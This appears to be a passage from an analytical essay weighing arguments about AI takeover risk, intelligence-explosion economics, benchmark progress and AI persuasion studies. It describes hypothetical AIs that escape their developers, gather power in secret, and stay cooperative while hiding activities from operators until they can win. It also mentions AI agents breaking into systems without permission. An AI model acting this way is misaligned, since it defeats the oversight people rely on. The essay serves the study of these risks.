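| Self-improvement | Needed: after the crossover, the system's own work gives the first project its lead | Helpful: an explosion would leave no time to correct a bad objective | Not needed: ordinary training produces the dangerous systems | Helpful: it could speed up progress, but none of the six premises mentions it |
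| Unlimited intelligence | Not needed: the machine has to exceed people greatly, not infinitely | Not needed: it has to be better than people at getting its way | Not needed: systems have to outthink whoever is checking them | Not needed: they have to beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power |
| A fixed goal | Needed: the machine protects its final goal from correction | Needed: the danger comes from a fixed objective that people stated badly | Not needed: people keep revising the objectives, and many goals lead to influence-seeking | Helpful: a lasting goal gives more reason to seek power, but the premises require only planning |
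| Sudden takeover | Needed: the first superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage | Helpful: people would have less time to react | Helpful: he calls fast takeoff "a key risk factor" but is scared without it | Helpful: power could also pass to many systems over years |
| Consciousness | Not needed: he defines superintelligence by performance | Not needed: what matters is how good the machine's decisions are | Not needed: training selects for behaviour | Not needed: the premises concern what systems can do |
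| Nearness in time | Not needed: he allows that it may be decades away | Not needed: an asteroid due in 2069 would deserve attention now | Not needed: he gives no date | Needed for his figure: the systems must be feasible by 2070 |

Some of these judgments are open to dispute. Bostrom also considered a world with many competing AIs and thought it could go badly too. But his main argument for catastrophe begins with one superintelligence that nobody can oppose.

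Kelly's argument about infinity and Searle's Chinese room do not apply to any of the four versions, and Ng's comparison with Mars applies only to Carlsmith's, which has a deadline. Hanson, Cegłowski, Walsh and Chollet attacked self-improvement or sudden takeover when the best-known version of the argument needed both. Their objections were relevant and lost some of their importance only because other people wrote new versions.

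Those new versions also have premises that Bostrom's did not. Christiano assumed that people would use AI throughout the economy, the police and the army before they lost control, and he noted that this becomes less likely the faster AI improves. If Brooks is right that factories will take decades to adopt new software, that is a reason to doubt the gradual story but not the sudden one. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said that some risk would remain if one removed almost any of the factors he listed. That is probably true of each factor separately, but removing several at once might leave very little risk.

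### Karnofsky's millions of copies

Even the table's modest entries for intelligence require machines that are better than people at something important. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that machines merely as capable as people could be enough. His essay "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined" starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more computation than running it. If training takes 10³⁰ operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second, the computers that did the training could then run about 317 million copies for a year. He thought those copies could win if they decided to work together against humanity, even if none of them was a genius.

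Christiano had said something similar the year before in an AXRP interview (2021). He imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". He argued that by then people would already have made a collective system much more powerful than themselves, which could stop them if they tried to reverse the decision.

Karnofsky's argument does not depend on how far intelligence can rise above the human level. It also answers Chollet on his own terms. Chollet said that power belongs to civilizations rather than individual minds, and several hundred million minds with a shared purpose are more like a civilization. They would have to share that purpose, but copies of one system may well have the same goals, which would make cooperation easier for them than for people. They would also have the same weaknesses, so a test that exposed a weakness in one copy would expose it in all of them.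 And they would depend on people for electricity and repairs, as in Cegłowski's island example, unless they had already spent years doing useful work that included running the power stations.

### Did the proponents shift their ground?

A critic from 2016 might reasonably find this unfair. Cegłowski answered the argument people were making at the time, and he could not have answered posts Christiano hadn't written yet. He might add that proponents who give up a premise after years of criticism should admit the critics were right about it, and that the argument supports a weaker conclusion without that premise.

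Garfinkel used the term "justification drift" for the worst version of this problem, in which a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons change. He compared it to a warning light on a car's dashboard, a sign that people might have decided on the conclusion first. Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published an interview with him, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. Answering questions online afterwards, he said he no longer found the central argument of Bostrom's book very compelling, though he still regarded AI safety as a high priority.

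Garfinkel, in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, recalled that a few years earlier many effective altruists had expected advanced AI to arrive soon and suddenly, and had thought all the existing criticisms weak. He was confident that average views had since changed, but doubted that new evidence could fully explain the change. The arguments for continuous progress could have appeared ten years earlier, and some had. Machine learning had already largely replaced older kinds of AI when Bostrom's book came out. He concluded that either the old views or the new ones contained a mistake.

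Others remembered it differently. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who had written about AI risk for years, replied that he had noticed problems with the classic arguments and was pessimistic for other reasons. Another participant said that few people had changed their minds, that younger researchers had arrived who agreed more with Christiano than with MIRI, and that by the summer of 2017 staff at leading organizations were already saying that something else had replaced the "Bostrom/Yudkowsky model". A third participant sided with Garfinkel, and nobody had a survey that could settle the disagreement.

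Whoever is right about the history, the charge of shifting ground is stronger against the community than against its individual members. Yudkowsky continued to expect a sudden takeoff, and Christiano had doubted it publicly since at least 2014, in Grace's reading group, so neither man quietly swapped one argument for another. But people who kept giving money or changing careers because of arguments they no longer believed owed someone an explanation. Garfinkel also concluded that the community, having been slow to see the faults in its old arguments, should worry about how well it could judge the new ones.

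Replacing a premise is a concession about the old argument, but the new one has to be judged separately. Not all the later versions were invented to escape criticism. Russell had argued in 2014 that badly stated objectives were dangerous, without assuming a fast takeoff, and Muehlhauser and Salamon had warned in 2012 against depending on detailed stories.

The complaint about weaker conclusions is largely correct. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano guessed that failing to align AI would make the future 10% worse in expectation. He said he had made up the figure, but thought the right one was below 50%. His guess and Carlsmith's 5% suggest a much weaker claim than that catastrophe is a "plausible default outcome", the phrase in the argument map of Bostrom's book, though Bostrom gave no figure to compare.

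The outcome may be different as well as less likely. A Vox article on *What failure looks like* described the first part as a story about human irrelevance, not extinction. A commenter on the post objected that such readings were too mild, because by then any effective army would consist of robots, and people who lost control of it could lose everything else. Christiano's text supports both readings, since he described leaders who give an order that nobody obeys but left open what would happen to everyone else.

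A slower disaster would give people more time to study weaker systems and pass laws, and less reason to solve every problem in advance. They may still not have much time, though. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports a forecast by Tom Davidson, a researcher who modelled the takeoff, that AI would go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, by economic value, to 100% in about three years, and become significantly superhuman within another year. The same article compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where no point is much lower than the one a millimetre before it. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* adds that gradual progress might make people careless. The physicists of 1945 checked whether their bomb would ignite the atmosphere because there was one obvious moment when it might. Researchers who improve an AI a little every month may never reach a moment that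 seems to call for such a check.

### Does *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* need a sudden jump?

Yudkowsky did not want a weaker conclusion. In September 2025, he and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods will kill every person on Earth. Engineers train AI without understanding what goes on inside it, they say, so it will end up with goals that nobody chose. A superintelligence with such goals would have no use for humans and would win any fight with them. People will also get only one real try at controlling it, because they have to develop their method on AI that is too weak to kill them, and the method then has to work the first time on AI that is strong enough.

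Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, objected in her review that this depends on a sudden leap in ability, which the book barely argues for. If AI improves in small steps, researchers can learn from each system before they build the next. The philosopher William MacAskill also criticized the book's reliance on a sudden leap. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied to Collier that the thesis doesn't require a fast takeoff.

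The book's story partly supports Harms. Its AI, Sable, escapes from the company that made it and starts gathering power in secret. For some time it avoids making itself much more intelligent, because it can't be sure that a more intelligent version would want the same things. Graves had mentioned this difficulty in his reply to Cegłowski. The takeover is well under way before any intelligence explosion, which fits Yudkowsky's remark in 2017 that self-improvement is only one input. He also complained, in his exchange with Christiano, that whenever he sketched an example, people assumed his whole view rested on it.

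An AI's behavior can also change suddenly even if its capabilities grow gradually. Yudkowsky told Christiano that an AI able to hide 95% of its activities from its operators would wait, while one able to hide all of them would strike. Suppose that an AI's chance of winning a fight with humanity starts at zero and rises by five percentage points a year, and that it will act only when the chance is above 90%. For eighteen years people would see a steadily improving and perfectly cooperative machine, and in the nineteenth it would attack. The influence-seeking systems Christiano describes behave the same way, so he and Yudkowsky agreed about this more than their argument over takeoff suggests.

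The example assumes, however, that the AI is patient and never makes a mistake. Real systems that are still becoming more capable might act too early, as Sotala expected of AIs with rivals, or lie so clumsily that someone notices. Gradual progress gives researchers more chances to see such mistakes. Christiano himself warned that they might waste those chances, because people who are good at fixing small failures may never see a medium-sized failure that frightens them into doing more.

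So Collier's objection seriously weakens the claim that a superintelligence would certainly kill everyone, though it doesn't refute the claim that one could, even after decades of smooth progress. To defend the stronger claim, Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that nothing researchers learn from weaker systems will make the first dangerous one safe. This is easy to believe if the dangerous system is a huge leap beyond anything before it, but much harder if it is only slightly more capable than a system researchers have studied for months. In that case, pointing out that the two systems are on opposite sides of a threshold is not enough to show that what researchers learned from the weaker one won't make the stronger one safe.

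## What research since 2020 has found about diminishing returns

The size of the leap the first dangerous system makes will depend partly on whether the difficulty of AI research grows faster than AI's ability to do it. Yudkowsky raised this question in 2013 and hoped economists would study it. Economists have since quantified the diminishing-returns objection, which Allen and Greaves, Walsh, and Chollet had supported mainly with examples.

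### Eighteen times the researchers

Engineers have doubled the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years since the early 1970s, a trend known as Moore's law. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, showed that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. They define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. By this measure, productivity in chip research fell by about 6.8% a year, and chip density kept growing by about 35% a year only because the number of researchers kept rising. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in the working paper that preceded the article, found similar falls for crop yields and for the treatment of cancer and heart disease. They estimated that research productivity in the US economy as a whole had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s.

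This strongly supports Chollet's claim that fields get harder as they advance. But Bloom and his co-authors count an idea as something that raises output by a fixed percentage, and they say a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. In chips, that growth continued. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. If denser chips could have done the research themselves, in proportion to their density, the supply of research would have grown much faster than the difficulty.

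In a 2021 *New Yorker* essay, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang objected that software can't do this. His example is a compiler, a program that translates code written by people into instructions a machine can run. Like Yampolskiy's self-rewriting program, a compiler that translates itself gets faster at first and then stops improving until a programmer writes a better one. But an AI that could do the programmer's job would not be limited to a fixed method.

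### Thorstad's five reasons

"Against the singularity hypothesis", by the philosopher David Thorstad, is the fullest recent statement of the objection. Thorstad argues against the hypothesis that self-improving machines will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they surpass people by orders of magnitude. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He disputes only the growth that is supposed to follow, for five reasons.

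The first is that such growth would be extraordinary and so needs extraordinary evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Such growth would also have to last, and rapid growth often doesn't. A famous model from 1960 extrapolated world population growth and predicted an infinite population by 2026.

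Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the fish that are easiest to catch go first. After adjusting for inflation, drug companies got more than forty approved drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. He argues that replacing human researchers with AIs won't solve this, because the easy ideas are running out no matter who does the research.

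Third, a single bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process. Fourth, progress faces physical constraints. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

Fifth, intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. Thorstad cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

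This last argument has the same weakness as Felten's chess curve, since whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. Thorstad anticipated this objection and invited his opponents to supply a plausible measure that rises exponentially. One candidate now is the "time horizon" estimated by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of the tasks that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. On METR's software and research tasks, the time horizon has doubled every four to seven months. Developers were also using far more computing power each year, and the time horizon doesn't measure general intelligence, but it is closer to what matters for self-improvement than a chess rating is.

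Thorstad also argues that Chalmers and Bostrom never gave enough evidence to overcome these reasons for doubt. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. That is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Chalmers also confused intelligence with skill at design, because some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and didn't design a computer.

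Bostrom gives several reasons for expecting AI to be easy to improve. Thorstad finds some plausible but too modest, such as giving a system more hardware or more to read. He says others, such as the possibility that researchers are a single insight away from superintelligence, merely restate the hope that improvement will be easy. He also argues that Bostrom misread history by assuming that computers doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, when effort rose 18-fold. Bostrom's assumption would mean that recalcitrance, his term for the difficulty of improvement, falls as capacity rises.

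That correction weakens Bostrom's argument less than it seems to, because he defines recalcitrance as the effort needed for each unit of improvement, not for each percentage point. Chip density rose about three-million-fold while effort rose 18-fold, so each added transistor took far less effort than before. Thorstad's case against Bostrom therefore depends on his other point, that intelligence improves more slowly than hardware. He is right about this, and Bostrom gave no evidence about how hard it is to improve intelligence.

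Thorstad welcomes arguments for AI risk that don't need the hypothesis, including Carlsmith's, but thinks their proponents have more to prove. If AI improves slowly, rivals have time to compete and people have time to react. If AI systems are less powerful, proponents have to show how these systems could destroy humanity rather than just cause a financial disaster. If the danger is distant, safety research done today may not apply to the systems that eventually pose it.

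### What would count as evidence?

Harris (2024), in *Summary*, summarised the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. In a reply, Jaime Sevilla, who runs the research institute Epoch AI, pointed out that growth accelerates in standard economic models if AI can replace human labour, even when ideas keep getting harder to find. Thorstad answered that he had never called diminishing returns decisive. He had given them as one of five reasons for doubt, and was asking for an argument strong enough to outweigh them.

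Thorstad also denied that accelerating growth had been the norm in human history, and said the fastest growth ever sustained was exponential. Ryan Greenblatt, another participant, disagreed, and the population figures Christiano gave Felten in 2018 support Greenblatt's view. Some of the disagreement was about what "singularity" means. Owen Cotton-Barratt would apply it to an economy that grows more than tenfold in a decade, which could happen while people remained firmly in control, whereas Thorstad was writing about machines that far surpass humans.

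The most useful reply was from a reader called RobertM, who asked what evidence, short of an intelligence explosion itself, would convince Thorstad. Economists' answer is to measure whether the supply of AI researchers grows faster than AI research gets harder.

### The ratio that decides

The economists' model is adapted from one that Charles Jones, a co-author of the study of Moore's law, published in 1995. It applies to the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work AI does with a given amount of computing power:

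growth rate of efficiency ∝ (research input)^λ × (level reached)^−β

The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles progress. The exponent β is above 0 if ideas get harder to find. If β is positive and the number of researchers stays fixed, growth must slow down.

If AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the efficiency of their software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research input is then proportional to software efficiency, and the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to efficiency raised to the power λ − β. Growth speeds up if λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. In the growth equation used earlier for Felten's argument, *k* would be 1 + λ − β. The table gives two invented examples, one with λ/β above 1 and one with it below 1. In both, efficiency first doubles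 in 12 months.

| λ | β | λ/β | Fifth doubling takes | Tenth doubling takes | All ten take |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 21 months | 42 months | 20 years |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 7 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

Ideas get harder to find in both rows, so diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion, although Walsh's example of gains that halve each time might suggest they do. But even in the second row, a thousandfold improvement takes almost six years, so a ratio above 1 doesn't guarantee a takeoff in days or weeks.

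Researchers can estimate the ratio λ/β without knowing either value. If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, the ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates these rates at 0.92 and 0.86 a year in logarithmic units, so efficiency multiplies by about 2.5 each year and research staff by about 2.4. The resulting ratio of 1.07 means that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. A factor of 2 would be just enough to keep growth steady.

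Others have estimated the ratio for particular fields. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho did so for computer chess in 2024. In 2025 Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published one estimate by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson and another by Davidson and Thomas Houlden. Ho and Parker Whitfill published two more with Epoch AI that year. The figures below are the ones Tadepalli reports.

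| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | None given | 1–4 |

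Chess, the source of Felten's evidence, is the only field with a central value below 1. Most of the ranges include values above and below 1, so they are compatible with progress either accelerating or fizzling out.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, read this evidence more confidently in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They conclude that diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion, but warn that the data are limited. They calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half if the ratio stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else got in the way.

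The estimates don't justify that much confidence, partly because they depend on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli counts only staff. If effort also includes the computing power used in experiments, and triples every year, his ratio falls from 1.07 to 0.84.

Tadepalli also argues that a high ratio isn't enough, because the standard model treats researchers as interchangeable. It implies that enough first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, AI has to become more efficient at tasks it can already do while also learning new ones. If it only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. Learning new tasks without becoming more efficient spreads the same chips over more work, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

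He estimates that AI is learning new tasks fast enough, with a central value of 3.45 where 1 is needed, which makes efficiency the more likely obstacle. He ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges, and an explosion occurred in 49% of the runs. He warns that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion. It does show that, even if the model is right, the published data can't determine whether one would occur.

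### Is computing power the bottleneck?

AI researchers need to run experiments as well as think. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power for the final training of its models, and most of the rest for experiments. If a laboratory had a hundred times as many researchers but no more chips, they might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Yudkowsky's guess of a 50-fold speed-up had allowed for some waiting, but he had no data.

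How much the extra researchers would achieve depends on how well labour can replace computing power, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. Suppose labour and computing power start out equally important in a laboratory, which then multiplies its labour by 100 without adding computing power. In the economists' usual formula, an elasticity of 2 gives about 30 times as much research, because researchers find ways to learn from fewer or smaller experiments. An elasticity of 0.5 gives just under twice as much, and no amount of extra labour would more than double the output.

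In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the real figure from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first model indicates that computing power and labour are substitutes, as in the first case. Their second, which accounts for the growing size of the most advanced AI models, indicates that they are complements, as in the second case.

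The models give different results because nobody knows how large an experiment has to be. If researchers can test an idea only on a system nearly as large as the best ones, every experiment gets more expensive as the best systems grow. Chan and colleagues accept that an explosion driven by software alone would probably be impossible in that case, but add that researchers already predict the behaviour of large models from much smaller ones, and that better methods might let them predict more. The four companies' past spending can't settle how large experiments must be. Ho and Whitfill called for experiments in their 2025 article, "The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments". A laboratory could run a suitable experiment by giving some teams more staff and others more computing power.

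Tadepalli's 49% figure leaves out this problem, because his model covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not the computing power they would need for experiments and for training new systems. If either turned out to be a bottleneck, an explosion would be less likely than his simulations suggest.

A major training run can also last three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, which supports Cegłowski's doubts about a very fast takeoff. Developers can shorten the wait for a better model by improving an existing one after its main training, but nobody has shown how much improvement this allows.

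### AI researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently all of this was hypothetical, because AI did almost none of the research. AI now does much more of it, although most of the evidence comes from companies reporting on themselves. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that AI wrote over 80% of the code the company approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. In September it reported that AI was completing 26% of the company's research and development work under only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March.

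Neither figure measures how much faster research is going. A programmer who no longer types code may still spend the day deciding what to build and finding out why it failed. Anthropic arrived at the 26% by dividing its work into 378 categories and rating how far AI had automated each. Tadepalli notes that the company has not published the list of tasks or the individual ratings, so outsiders can't check them. Chan and colleagues also mention that GPT-6 still can't do some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers finish in hours or days.

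Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, made the most direct attempt to find out whether the feedback is already strong enough. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and multiply three numbers:

- how much efficiency improves for a given increase in research effort, which they put at 1;
- how much effective research effort rises with each point on the index, which is unknown;
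- how many points the index rises for a given improvement in efficiency, which they put at about 6.5.

Progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1, so each point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual productivity gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues looked at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies hadn't shown that AI made programmers any faster, and an influential one found that it slowed them down. By 2026, Anthropic's staff were saying that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would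 have required a more than ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, since it comes from the staff's own impressions. Technical workers in a separate survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

They conclude that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration on their own but seem to be getting stronger. An average over 16 points can hide a rise toward the end, and the latest models probably add more to research than earlier ones did. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

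The conclusion of "not yet" depends heavily on the first number, the yearly growth in efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, but they also cite estimates ranging from 2.5-fold for the largest models to tenfold for all the methods that go into an AI system. The table shows how the threshold changes if their other figures stay the same.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research effort | Productivity gain needed per point |
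|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

Under the tenfold estimate, 9% would already be enough. The resulting acceleration would be small and might be hard to notice at first, but it is a reason not to treat the conclusion as a safety margin. Tadepalli likewise found that the rate of efficiency progress accounts for more of the uncertainty than all his other inputs combined. The companies have the data that would reduce this uncertainty but haven't published them.

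### Acceleration that stalls

A feedback loop could also start and then fade. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to be better at improving some parts of AI development than others. For example, if AI can improve only a process that uses half of a system's computing power, the whole system can never become more than twice as efficient.

This is a measurable form of Chollet's argument about bottlenecks. Bottlenecks may also determine which kind of acceleration comes first. AI learns fastest where it can check its own answers, as in mathematics, programming and the tuning of algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that rapid progress in the near term is more likely in these areas than in all areas at once. An AI that advanced only in these areas could still be dangerous, because it could use its programming skill for hacking.

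The early critics rarely considered that companies could get around some of these limits by using revenue from better AI to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop can add to the software loop and might sustain an acceleration that software alone could not. The economic loop would be slower, because companies have to build factories and power stations and can face local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

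The critics were right that returns diminish and that bottlenecks matter. Bostrom's judgment that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely still lacks the evidence it needed in 2014. But Chollet went too far in inferring from the record of human science that self-improvement would be roughly linear, as did Thorstad in writing that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". If their confidence were justified, estimates of λ/β should be well below 1, but most of the central values are slightly above it. AI systems also now do a growing share of the work of improving AI, which people still did themselves when Walsh was writing.

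## What became of the other objections after 2020

The critics doubted more than self-improvement. Kelly denied that intelligence has a single measure or that it was growing exponentially, Chollet doubted that any machine would be very general, and Cegłowski doubted that a program could get its way by talking. In 2017 people could only argue about these claims, but there is now evidence on each.

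### One scale or many?

The Epoch Capabilities Index can combine many benchmarks into one score because a model that does better than another on one benchmark usually does better on most of the others. Epoch AI gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a score of about 126. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026.

A single score can leave out a lot, though. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding mathematical problem. But the model scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games that ordinary people can solve, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI found that the low score was partly due to the test's set-up, and that the model did about three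 times as well when it could keep its earlier reasoning. Even the tripled score is low for such games. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect this mixture of brilliance and odd failure.

Kelly was right that a single number doesn't show what a machine is bad at, but wrong that "smarter" means nothing, since people can easily say whether GPT-4 or GPT-6 Astra is more capable.

He was also wrong that AI wasn't growing exponentially "no matter how you measure it", at least if he meant this to hold for long. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, rose roughly 200-fold in three years, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR put a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, but warns that its present tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. So the evidence for exponential growth stops at about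 two working days, and most of it comes from software tasks.

Over the last two years of that period, scores on Epoch's index rose fairly steadily, by about 14 points a year. Felten's chess ratings raised the same problem, that progress looks linear on one scale and exponential on the other. The time horizon seems to me the better guide to danger, since a machine trying to take power would have to carry out long projects without help. But it doesn't show that intelligence itself doubles every few months, and Kelly could fairly reply that nobody knows what that would mean.

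### Chollet's tests, from grids to games

Chollet complained in 2019 that AI acquired its skills through enormous amounts of practice and couldn't learn new tasks quickly. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus consists of coloured-grid puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorizing old answers doesn't help much.

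For years language models did badly at this. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024, despite having far more training. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 76%. By 2026 the best models scored about 98%. ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, released a harder set of grids in 2025 and replaced the grids with the games of ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026.

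These games come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Before the launch, ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve all of them. The best AI model at launch scored less than 1%.

Six months later, GPT-6 Astra took the test with two different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its best score with each:

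| Harness | What the model can carry forward as it plays | Best score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to keep | 62.7% | About $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its hidden reasoning, with long conversations compressed | 99.9% | About $19,000 |

The 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with 62.7%. TNW admitted that many reports, including its own, had compared Sol's figure with the 99.9%. The Provider Adapter result still helps show what Astra can do. With that harness, Astra scored 96.7% even on the setting with no extra reasoning, so its difficulty under the Standard harness seems to have been mostly with memory.

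The number of moves is more relevant to Chollet's complaint. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people even when it won. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. OpenAI Five, the *Dota 2* program that Chollet criticized, had needed 45,000 years of practice at one game.

Counting moves leaves out everything Astra had learned before it saw the games, which was far more than any person could read in a lifetime. Chollet could say that Astra had practised earlier, though it had practised other things, and this somehow enabled it to learn an unfamiliar game in a few moves. On this test, more data and training produced an ability that he had doubted they would produce.

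ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", or artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do. Mike Knoop, who founded the organisation with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

Chollet reviewed ARC Prize's report before it came out. In December 2024 he had suggested that we will know AGI is here when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize is still looking for such tasks, and is now also considering how to test recursive self-improvement. The latter would have been a surprising project for Chollet in 2017, when he was arguing against an intelligence explosion.

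### Can a program talk people round?

Cegłowski thought that an AI without a body would be as helpless with people as Hawking would be with his cat. Graves replied that people, unlike cats, respond to words. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how well an AI's words persuade people.

The researchers, most of them at Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

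The human debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the average shift in opinion compared with the control group.

| Persuader | Shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
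| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI slowed to human speed | About 10 |
| AI | About 13 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their results improved too little to rule out chance. No debater beat the AI average by more than chance would explain.

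The AI seems to have won by writing more. It answered almost at once with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made it write at a human pace and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted the shift in opinion very well. Inaccurate claims persuaded participants about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

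In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants also made a second donation decision about four and a half months after the first, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on it.

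These results refute the claim, made in the Hawking's cat objection, that a program on a server can do nothing. An AI can influence people through text alone, and can do it better than very skilled people. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* recounts that AI agents also got into outside computer systems without permission in 2026. But neither the experiments nor the break-ins show that takeover is easy. The participants had agreed to talk to a stranger, many of the opinions they changed drifted back, and nobody asked them to do anything that would seriously harm them. Breaking into a system is also much easier than holding power against everyone who wants it back.

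### AI as a normal technology

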